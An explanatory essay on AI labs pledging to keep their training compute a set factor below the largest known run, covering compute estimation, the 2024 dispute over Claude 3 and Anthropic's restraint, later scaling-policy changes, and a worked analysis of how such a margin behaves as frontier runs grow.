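# Defining restraint relative to the largest known AI training run

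## Training compute and the idea of staying behind the frontier

Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want safety-minded developers to stay behind the frontier, which can mean either the most capable existing models or the largest. One way to quantify this is by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The developer promises never to train a model with more than a set fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run.

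### Training runs and how to measure them

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During a training run, computers pass data through the model (for a language model, text cut into small pieces called tokens) and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on numbers in a format called floating point. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one floating-point operation, or FLOP, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run.

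The total, measured in FLOP, is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9e20 FLOP (1.9 × 10^20) in a week. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 1e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the nonprofit research institute fills its database of AI models, describes two ways to estimate a training run's compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. The guide puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50%. For iGPT-L, an image model whose makers reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, this method gives 8.1e21 FLOP at an assumed 30% utilization. The second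 method counts operations from the model's design. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes twice as many. The total is therefore roughly six times the parameters times the tokens times the number of passes over the data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained once on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6e24 FLOP.

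People disagree about which stages of training to count. Pre-training, the long first stage on bulk data, took nearly all the compute in the models Heim and Koessler examined. Fine-tuning, the later shaping of the model, usually added around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They advise counting only pre-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead counts all compute used to improve the model before deployment. Heim and Koessler's fine-tuning figures date from May 2024, before the first reasoning models, which developers put through a heavier later stage of trial-and-reward training. A rule about staying behind the frontier would have to apply the same convention to the developer's run and the run it trails, or a lab could lower its figure by moving work into an uncounted stage.

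### Why compute stands in for capability

Researchers care about the total because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls predictably as training compute rises. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. A promise to trail in capability relies only on the first two correlations, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous a given capability is. But some abilities seem to jump at a certain scale while loss declines smoothly, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute does not trail by a fixed amount in capability.

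The link between training compute and capability has held well enough that researchers use it to find very large models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, looked for them at the top of benchmark leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests, because the models with the most training compute tend to score best. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) likewise treats compute as a useful proxy for capability.

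Raw training compute does not account for algorithmic efficiency (getting more capability from the same FLOP through better techniques) or for the computation spent when people use the finished model, which can also improve its answers. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. It says the Chinese company DeepSeek built the best openly available pre-trained model of its day with a tenth of the compute used for its nearest rival, Meta's Llama 3. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for such gains in technique, tracks capability better, but Heim and Koessler judge it much harder to measure, which is the main reason for using the raw figure.

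### The motives for trailing

One reason to stay behind the frontier is to avoid spurring on rivals. When a lab demonstrates a more capable system, competitors feel pressure to respond and investors put money into the field. Engineers elsewhere also learn that the result is possible, which may be a good part of what they need to reproduce it. A lab that trails the frontier reveals little that its competitors do not already know.

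It could avoid all of this by training nothing, or only small models, but that would limit its research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level. It also says that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model with the help of AI feedback guided by written principles) and debate (having models argue opposing sides before a judge), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change with scale, and if large models turn out to be dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. Anthropic concluded that it had to avoid both speeding up dangerous technology and being so cautious that careful researchers only ever worked on systems far behind the frontier.

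A promise to trail by a modest distance is an attempt to satisfy both demands. In an online discussion of Anthropic's statement, one commenter reported an employee as saying roughly that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not in the lead, so as not to speed up the race. This is hearsay about an unnamed person, but it is plainer than the official text.

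Anthropic is one well-known case of a lab holding back. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, recounts that the company finished training the first Claude in 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

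The episode shows that one lab's restraint does not prevent a race when another lab is ready to race. It is less clear whether the restraint delayed the race. A commenter in the same online discussion guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had heard about Claude and that this helped prompt ChatGPT. Another commenter ranked a lab's options from least to most acceleration of the field: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it to customers. If that ranking is right, training and release are separate choices, and a rule about one does not restrict the other.

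The main objection to staying behind the frontier is that a trailing lab has less influence. Amodei wanted a "race to the top", in which a successful company's safety practices put pressure on its competitors to match them. By 2024 Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. A lab with weaker products will also struggle to raise the money for frontier training. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million and expected the next generations of frontier models to cost about $1 billion and then about $10 billion. But a trailing lab will need less money, since the cost of a run is roughly proportional to its compute.

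It is unclear how much influence the lead provides. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, that similar policies at rival labs do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because shared pressure from regulators could explain the similarity equally well. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because he had withheld Claude, which is evidence that holding back can also bring influence. Some critics think that building frontier models adds to the competitive pressure whatever the builder intends. Dubach describes Anthropic as having become, by 2026, one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up its models.

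Another objection from the online discussion applies to close followers as much as to leaders. The commenter argued that if nobody can predict which abilities will appear at the next scale, it is prudent to stop scaling and work out how the existing abilities arose, for instance by studying what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic's case for large models depends on the claim that researchers cannot learn the same things from smaller ones. Someone who doubts that claim will see little reason for a lab to follow the frontier closely instead of stopping.

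### What "not advancing the frontier" could mean

A lab that promises not to advance the frontier has to say what would count as advancing it. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic explained that it eventually released Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The word "public" matters because labs also have unreleased models, so a system can be ahead of every publicly available model and still be behind a competitor's unreleased one.

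Benchmark scores are the most natural measure because they come closest to what people mean by capability, but different tests favor different models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it was the most capable public system by some measures, and people disputed whether the company had broken a promise. A developer also learns the scores only after training the model, when it has already spent the money and is most tempted to release. Heim and Koessler add that benchmarks go out of date quickly and that a developer could escape a rule by adjusting its score on a particular test without changing much about the model.

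Under a second possible definition, a lab shows restraint by waiting to release a model until someone else has released one at least as good. This is close to what Anthropic did in 2022, and anyone can check the order of releases afterward. But the rule covers only releases, so a lab could follow it while training the most powerful model in the world and using it internally. News of that model might still get out.

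Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. Heim and Koessler note that companies plan large runs carefully because these runs use tens of thousands of chips, and that a developer can estimate the total from the architecture and the amount of data. The developer can therefore decide to comply before the run begins. The number is also hard to game, because with the same algorithms, a smaller run generally produces a weaker model. Outsiders could in principle verify it through the companies that supply the computing power, without seeing the model's design or data.

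Heim and Koessler make these points in favor of something milder than a promise to stay behind the frontier. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and they hold that a crude measure should generally come with light, provisional requirements. A limit on the size of a lab's training runs is neither light nor provisional for the lab. Their arguments show that a compute rule is workable, but not that compute is the right thing to restrict.

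### How fast the largest runs grow

A rule defined relative to the frontier moves as fast as the frontier does. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, version of 5 November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the trend has risen about 10,000-fold over the whole period. The uncertainty in the yearly rate compounds, so three years of growth would make the runs 64 times larger at 4x a year and 216 times larger at 6x.

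"Frontier" here refers to size. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training compute grows a little more slowly in broader samples. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year for AI models of all kinds since 2010. Its earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data to May 2024, estimated 4.1x for notable models, which is why older papers, such as Heim and Koessler's, give a fourfold yearly increase.

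Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips in parallel, better chips and longer runs. Run length may be the first of these to stop increasing. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical and expects frontier systems to reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. If that means a third of the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained, losing it would cut growth from 5x to about 3x a year, unless developers compensated with more chips. Epoch AI still expects present trends to continue through 2030.

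One way a developer can define its restraint as the record changes is by a relative margin, which requires its run to stay at least a factor k below the largest known run. If k is 10 and the record is about 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the developer could use up to about 5e25 FLOP. This limit rises whenever a larger run becomes publicly known.

A fixed threshold is a compute figure, such as the 1e25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, that does not change when others train larger models. A developer can check its own plans against it without knowing the size of its rivals' training runs.

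## The dispute over whether Claude 3 broke a promise

The best-known pledge to stay behind the frontier set no numerical limit. In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and advertised the largest, Claude 3 Opus, as the leader in its field. Many people in AI safety, and at least one early investor, had understood that Anthropic would not do this. They and the company's defenders disagreed about what Anthropic had promised and what would count as advancing the frontier.

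### What people had understood

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His remark became public around the launch of Claude 3. The wording appears in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but a forum user who had read the original said it is no longer online. One participant in the debate asked whether the conversation took place before or after September 2023, when Anthropic published its first safety policy. If it was before, Amodei could have been describing a strategy that the company later replaced.

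The writer Gwern, who has followed the scaling of AI models for years, gave a fuller account in March 2024 in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. He had discussed scaling with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. He came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give customers only second-best models. It would wait for a competitor to release a better model and then catch up. Gwern thought the company's behavior had fitted this policy until Claude 3, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

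The two accounts agree on the main point, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. They are not fully independent, though, because Gwern wrote his after Moskovitz had spoken, and for that reason. Gwern was also recalling a conversation from roughly sixteen months earlier, and he described a policy and an impression, whereas Moskovitz used the word "committed".

Amodei's public remarks were vaguer. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, he said that Anthropic shouldn't build models "way bigger than other orgs are building them" and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic had not caused the field's recent acceleration but had done a lot to stay on the frontier once it happened. A critic in the LessWrong thread conceded that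 neither remark ruled out pushing the frontier but thought that both strongly suggested staying slightly behind it. Another reader thought the Patel interview was fully consistent with releasing a model on a par with GPT-4 long after GPT-4 came out.

Employees had talked in similar terms. A footnote to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, who said the company wanted to avoid "making things worse" by advancing capabilities or feeding a race. The same post describes restraint as Anthropic's "vibe" around 2022, but never a hard public commitment. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a later discussion of the launch, one participant summarized the allegation that senior staff had privately told people the company would stay at or behind the frontier, and noted that nobody had quotes to support it.

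### What Anthropic announced

In its launch post of 4 March 2024, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3 "sets new industry benchmarks" and that Opus beat its peers on most of the common tests, "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also described being at the frontier as the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes. In 2023 it had made a different argument, that safety researchers needed to study large models.

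Anthropic's scores were less clear-cut than its written claims. It mostly compared Opus with the first public version of GPT-4, which was then a year old. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and the person who opened the LessWrong thread found that a November 2023 version of Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer Turbo model with optimized prompts. Turbo had no score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the LessWrong poster thought Opus probably outperformed every version of GPT-4 on it by a substantial margin.

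Independent tests gave mixed results. A LessWrong user tested the models on 267 word-grouping puzzles from *The New York Times*. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the next-best model, Mistral Large, 17.7. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called Anthropic's self-reported results "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. On 27 March, in *The king is dead*, he noted that Claude 3 had passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. His comment that the rest of the industry had taken a year to catch up could support either side.

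Opus was roughly level with the best public models, ahead on some tests and behind on others. Whether that was a "meaningful" advance depends partly on whether catching up with a leading model that was already a year old counts as one.

### The case against Anthropic

One critic argued in the LessWrong thread that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus beat its peers. In the critic's view, the launch post was misleading if Opus did not beat them, and if it did, Anthropic had misled the people it had led to expect restraint.

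The more serious charge was that Anthropic had benefited from the impression. People who believe that AI could be catastrophic are reluctant to fund or join a company that is racing to build it, and a reputation for staying behind made Anthropic easier to support. The critic thought it implausible that the company didn't know people believed this, and pointed out that it had never tried to correct them. Nobody in the exchange identified any investment or hire that depended on the impression. But one participant, who had reportedly been sharing ideas with Anthropic, wrote after the launch that they would probably stop for a while.

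Critics also cited a leaked pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. They saw this as incompatible with a promise never to take a meaningful lead. Gwern argued that a company can train an excellent model without releasing it, and that two leading firms could keep the market to themselves because any newcomer would know that they could cut prices or release improvements they had held back. His opponents found it hard to believe that investors would give billions of dollars to a company that had promised never to sell a substantially better product than its main rival. Gwern replied that a startup, evidently OpenAI, had raised even more while telling investors to think of their money as a donation.

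In a later discussion, one critic wrote that if outsiders can't hold a company to its advertising because advertising always exaggerates, they can't hold it to much at all. On this view, outsiders should have objected when Anthropic claimed to have done what it had supposedly promised not to do, whatever the benchmarks showed.

### The case for Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in the LessWrong thread in March 2024 that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining and never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He recalled something "more amorphous": Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He wrote that the strategy was more explicit by the launch, because the company had published rules and would scale and deploy only within them.

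Hubinger added later that he had basically never heard of the supposed commitment before Claude 3 came out, despite long involvement in the field and regular conversations with senior staff. When a critic replied that another Anthropic employee had called it widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined, Hubinger said that only general talk about strategy had been widespread. His testimony is good evidence that Anthropic did not present restraint to everyone as a binding rule, but it can't establish what Amodei told Moskovitz in private.

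Other defenders argued that even if the promise was real, Anthropic had kept it. OpenAI had continued to scale up and would no doubt soon release something stronger, so Anthropic could match OpenAI's year-old model and still be behind. Some also thought that a strong competitor would draw investment away from less careful companies, though one critic doubted that OpenAI had found it any harder to raise money.

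In the June 2024 LessWrong discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If the report is accurate, Anthropic did not accept its defenders' claim that Opus was no advance. The reported answer does not show whether Anthropic had such a policy in 2022.

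The evidence best supports a middle position. Amodei described a strategy of restraint to at least two people, who took it seriously, and Anthropic benefited from their belief without making an enforceable public commitment. It then changed its approach, or at least its emphasis, without telling the people who had relied on the earlier one. Another commenter in the June 2024 discussion concluded that outsiders should read a lab's commitment as a statement of what it currently expects to want, unless they can see how someone would sue or fine it for a breach.

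### Applying a compute rule

A compute rule would have removed some of the ambiguity. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6e25 FLOP of training compute, GPT-4 used 2.1e25, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, used 5.0e25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was therefore the largest known run when Claude 3 launched, at about 3.1 times the size of Opus. The table shows how several possible rules would apply.

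| Rule | Highest compute allowed | Claude 3 Opus (1.6e25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Not the largest run | just under 5.0e25 | passes |
| At least 2 times smaller | 2.5e25 | passes |
| At least 3.2 times smaller (half an order of magnitude) | 1.6e25 | too close to call |
| At least 4 times smaller | 1.25e25 | fails |
| At least 10 times smaller | 5.0e24 | fails |

Whether Anthropic broke a promise with Claude 3 depends on the margin factor. The public statement closest to a compute rule is Amodei's podcast remark about not building models "way bigger" than other organizations' models. Opus was easily within that limit, since it was smaller than GPT-4. A promise to stay a factor of four behind would have been much stronger, and no one has claimed that Anthropic made one.

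The result also depends on the date of the comparison. When Anthropic planned Opus, the largest known run was probably GPT-4, which used only about 1.3 times as much compute as Opus. Opus would still not have been the largest run, but it would have failed even the twofold margin that it passes against Gemini.

The estimates are too imprecise to support a fine judgment. Epoch AI rates all three as low-precision. It inferred the Opus figure from benchmark scores, a method that misses the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Opus as low as 7.3e24 FLOP or as high as 3.5e25. At the lower figure, Opus would easily pass the fourfold rule, while at the upper one it would fail even the twofold rule. The finding that Opus was not the largest run is more secure, because it holds across this range if the Gemini figure is right. Because the Opus figure was inferred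 from the model's capability, it also provides little independent evidence of how far Anthropic trailed in training compute. However, Epoch AI notes that Opus is known to have used a similar amount of compute to GPT-4.

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released a year later in May 2025, is 1.5e26 FLOP. Its figure for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run on the same list, is 4.6e26, again about 3.1 times as much. Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 is wide, so the ratio could be anywhere between 2.3 and 9.

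A compute limit would also have been a different promise from the one Gwern and Moskovitz described, which concerned launches. It would have forbidden Anthropic to train the frontier models that, in Gwern's account, it meant to keep to itself, but allowed it to release the most capable model in the world if that model took less compute to train. Opus came close to being such a model, since it beat the original GPT-4 on most tests with what was probably a slightly smaller run.

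### From rivals' models to dangerous capabilities

By the time of the dispute, Anthropic had already moved to a different kind of commitment. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first of its kind. Under the policy, Anthropic tested its models for dangerous capabilities and sorted them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Higher levels required stricter security and release conditions.

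This policy did not mention who was ahead. In a passage that a commenter quoted in the June 2024 discussion, Anthropic said it defined the levels by the risk a model added, without counting the effects of other companies' language models, because otherwise each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's, leading to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could therefore take the lead if its safeguards were good enough, but it would have to stop if they weren't, even if it was far behind.

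Critics of the Claude 3 launch objected less to the policy than to the way it had replaced the earlier understanding. One wrote that they had read the policy as a promise to scale responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier. The policy's text neither confirmed nor contradicted this reading.

The policy did include a relative compute threshold, but it compared Anthropic's models only with the company's own earlier ones. A fourfold increase in effective compute over an earlier model triggered a full round of safety tests. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it reported that the model solved 64% of problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus, without reaching the fourfold threshold. One commenter thought such a jump should have required the full tests and that the threshold was too high.

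Measuring capability instead of distance did not make the commitments more durable. The original policy required Anthropic to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. The company dropped this requirement in an October 2024 revision, and when Claude Opus 4 came out the following May, critics accused it of having done so quietly.

### The lead condition of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic's policy again took competitors into account. According to the news site Futurism, the company dropped its central 2023 commitment to stop training and withhold a system if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A commentator in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that the main change is that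 Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This reverses the reasoning of the 2023 text, in which a rival's dangerous model was no excuse. It also reverses the older idea of trailing the frontier. Under the policy Gwern described, Anthropic held back a release that would have moved it ahead of the public frontier, and a competitor's release freed it to follow. Under the lead condition, it would consider a pause only if it was already well ahead. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every lab adopted the same condition, none would be bound to pause. The launch of ChatGPT after Anthropic had held Claude back suggests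 that Kaplan's argument has some force, but a close race is also when keeping a promise to pause would have required a sacrifice.

The lead condition raises the same questions as "meaningfully advance". Someone has to decide whether to measure a lead in compute, test scores or months, how large a lead is significant, and whether competitors' unreleased models count. A lab that promises to trail the largest known run has to stay below it even if a larger secret run exists, so not knowing about the secret run makes the lab more cautious than necessary. But a lab that promises to pause only when it has a significant lead can cite the possibility of a secret run as a reason to continue.

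## How a margin below the largest run behaves as runs grow

With a number in place, a dispute like the one over Claude 3 would turn on a short formula. Let C be the training compute of the developer's own run, L the training compute of the largest known run, and k the margin factor. The developer promises that

C ≤ L / k

The right-hand side is the developer's ceiling. It changes with L, so the practical meaning of k depends on how fast the largest runs grow.

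### The margin as a delay

Suppose L grows by a factor g each year. After t years the largest run is L × g^t and the ceiling is L × g^t / k. The developer may train a run as large as today's record once the ceiling has climbed to L, which happens when g^t equals k. Taking logarithms gives the wait in years:

t = ln k / ln g

The delay is the time the largest run takes to grow k-fold. Margins of 2, 4 and 8 put the developer one, two and three doubling times behind the record, respectively.

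The table shows the delay in months at the middle and both ends of Epoch AI's range for yearly growth. These delays, and the ceilings and waiting times in the examples below, come from the formula and are not Epoch AI's estimates.

| Margin factor k | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 4 | 12.0 months | 10.3 months | 9.3 months |
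| 10 | 19.9 months | 17.2 months | 15.4 months |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of k. Moving from k = 10 to k = 100 cuts a developer's largest permitted run to a tenth and adds another 17 months to the delay, the same as the first factor of ten. The developer's costs also fall by more than the margin alone suggests, because it buys its compute later than the leader did. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continues, and if the cost of a run follows chip prices, a run that the leader made 17 months ago would now cost a little over 40% less.

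For comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A developer with k = 10 would therefore trail in compute by longer than the widest gap yet seen between the two countries. But these gaps are in capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks, and a lab can narrow them with better techniques. A developer that follows a margin rule can do the same, so it will usually trail by less in capability than in compute.

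### A ceiling that keeps rising

If the record grows fivefold a year from today's 5e26 FLOP, the ceiling for k = 10 reaches 2.5e26 after one year and 1.25e27 after two. After two years, the developer could train a run 2.5 times the size of today's record without breaking its promise, and after three years, one more than 12 times the size. The ceiling grows at the same rate as the record for any value of k, so a larger k only delays when the developer may reach each size and doesn't rule out any size permanently.

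How much a delay is worth depends on what makes a large model dangerous. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) make this point about what they call frontier-connected thresholds, which would attach reporting or transparency duties to any model within a set distance of the largest one to date. They write that whether such thresholds are better than absolute ones depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its compute relative to the frontier. The same question divides people over a promise to trail. If the first model of a given size is the risky one, because nobody has yet seen what it can do or because it spurs rivals on, then a developer that lets others go first avoids most of the harm. If every model above a certain size is dangerous, the developer will still add another dangerous model, 10 or 17 months late.

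Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, which is the band a developer with a margin of k = 10 would stay out of. They forecast 6 to 8 a year within half an order of magnitude, which corresponds to k of about 3.2. These numbers hold roughly steady while the runs themselves grow many times larger. A developer with k = 10 would thus see many larger models released each year, and its own release would be unlikely to draw much attention for its size.

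These counts are rough. The 90% intervals for the one-order band run from 6 models a year to 35. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the intervals contained every actual count, but the median estimate for 2021 was 9 and the actual count was 19. The steadiness of the counts also depends on their assumption that developers will keep dividing compute among models of different relative sizes much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

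The delay formula assumes that the record grows smoothly. This is reasonable over several years. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found growth of 4 to 5 times a year for notable models, for large language models and for the ten largest models at each date. Over a year or two, however, the record moves in jumps. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model released in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8e25 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already used 5e25 in 2023, so the record did not change in 2024. xAI's Grok 3 then raised it about ninefold, and Grok 4 raised it by only about a tenth more.

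A developer with k = 4 would have had a ceiling of 1.25e25 FLOP throughout 2024. On the day it accepted the Grok 3 figure, its ceiling would have risen to 1.15e26 FLOP, more than twice the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Whenever the record jumps by more than a factor of k, a developer that was well below the old record is allowed to go straight to a run larger than that record.

### When to read the record, and what to count

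A usable rule has to specify when the developer looks up L, the size of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning describe an arrangement in which a regulator would take the size of the largest model in existence at the start of each three-month period and apply it to everything trained during that period. The figure is never more than three months old, and at fivefold annual growth the record rises about 1.5-fold in that time.

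A developer could read L when it starts training or when it releases the model. If those dates are six months apart and g = 5, L grows 2.2-fold in between, so reading it at release gives a ceiling 2.2 times higher. Reading it at the start adds six months to the delay. With k = 4, the developer would release its model about 16 months after the leader released a similar one, instead of 10. That is nearly the same delay as k = 10 with L read at release.

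The choice of date matters more as runs take longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, toward the economic limit of about nine months. Epoch AI also notes, in a study of how long chips stay in frontier use, that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. If a model trained for nine months and was released three months later, the record would grow fivefold between the start of training and the release.

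Reading L at release has a worse defect: the developer must choose the size of its run before it knows the ceiling. Suppose k = 2 and a run takes a year from start to release. A developer confident that the record will grow fivefold in that year can begin a run 2.5 times larger than the existing record and still expect to comply. If no rival then sets a record, as happened in 2024, the developer will own the largest model in the world and will have broken its promise after spending the money. If L is read at the start instead, the developer knows the ceiling before it begins the run, though it must still plan its hardware in advance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at about half a year for buying tens of thousands of chips and at one to two years for building a data center. Over two years the ceiling could rise 16-fold or 36-fold, depending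 on whether the record grows 4x or 6x a year.

The ceiling has to apply to a developer's unreleased models, or the developer could train a model of any size and keep it for internal use. When setting the ceiling, the developer can count only the rival runs it knows about, and some of the largest may be secret. If it counts a rival's run only once the model is on sale, a three-month gap between training and release lowers its ceiling by a third. It can avoid this by counting a run once there is a credible statement that it is finished. It should not count planned runs, because then a rival's press release about a future data center would raise the ceiling before the rival had trained a larger model.

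If the two sides of the formula count different stages of training, the real margin can be far from the stated one. Suppose the leader spends as much compute after pre-training as on pre-training itself, and the public figure covers only pre-training. A developer that counts all its own compute and keeps k = 4 against that figure is actually eight times below the leader. If instead the public figure covers everything and the developer leaves out a later stage as large as the compute it does count, a stated margin of 4 is actually 2.

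A developer might resume training one of its older models, or start from one that a rival has made freely available. Unless the rule counts the compute already spent on that model, the developer could match the largest run through a series of runs that each stay under the ceiling. A strict rule would also address models trained on a larger model's outputs, since part of their ability comes from the larger model's compute.

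The public figure for L may change after the developer has acted on it. In *Old/New*, Poleg charts the highest training compute in Epoch AI's database month by month and cautions that figures for recent and undisclosed models can be revised. Suppose better evidence lowers the record from 5e26 to 3e26 FLOP. With k = 4, the ceiling drops from 1.25e26 to 7.5e25, and the revision alone puts a developer halfway through a 1e26 run in breach. The simplest remedy is to use the figure from the reading date for the whole of that run and apply the revision only to later runs.

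Some developers might prefer a ceiling that can never fall. If the record were overstated, that ceiling would stay too high until a real run overtook the inflated figure. Using the same formula as for the delay, this would take about five months at fivefold annual growth if the record were overstated by a factor of 2, and ten months if by a factor of 4.

### Adoption by one developer or by all

The margin works as a delay only while somebody else keeps setting records. If every developer keeps k above 1, nobody can set a new record, so L stays constant and the rule becomes a fixed cap. The delay becomes infinite, because g is 1 and its logarithm is zero. With a record of 5e26 FLOP and k = 4, no developer could train a run larger than 1.25e26 FLOP. This would severely restrict the record holder, whose next run could be at most a quarter the size of its record run.

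Such a cap is only as reliable as the compute estimates it is based on. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores, like the one for Claude 3 Opus, are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With k = 2, a developer could comply by training at half the record, and outsiders who overestimated the run by that factor would list it as a new record. Everyone's ceiling would then rise by a tenth. A margin of 4 would prevent this for errors of typical size, but not for the largest ones.

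If one large developer stays outside the arrangement, each record it sets raises L and every adopter's ceiling in the same proportion. In the long run, the ceilings grow at the outsider's pace, or at the pace of the fastest if there are several. If the outsider starts behind the record, the ceilings stay flat until it catches up. For example, if its largest run is one-fifth the size of the record and its runs grow fivefold a year, the ceilings stay flat for a year and then rise again.

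The pause might be short even if the outsider had far less hardware than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI rates Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, so the Horinger site would have the equivalent of about 105,000. xAI built a cluster of similar size, with over 100,000 H100s, to train Grok 3. The owners of the Horinger site may not devote all of it to one run, and Huawei's chips may be harder to use together than Nvidia's. Still, a developer with a fraction of the leaders' capacity could plausibly match the largest known run.

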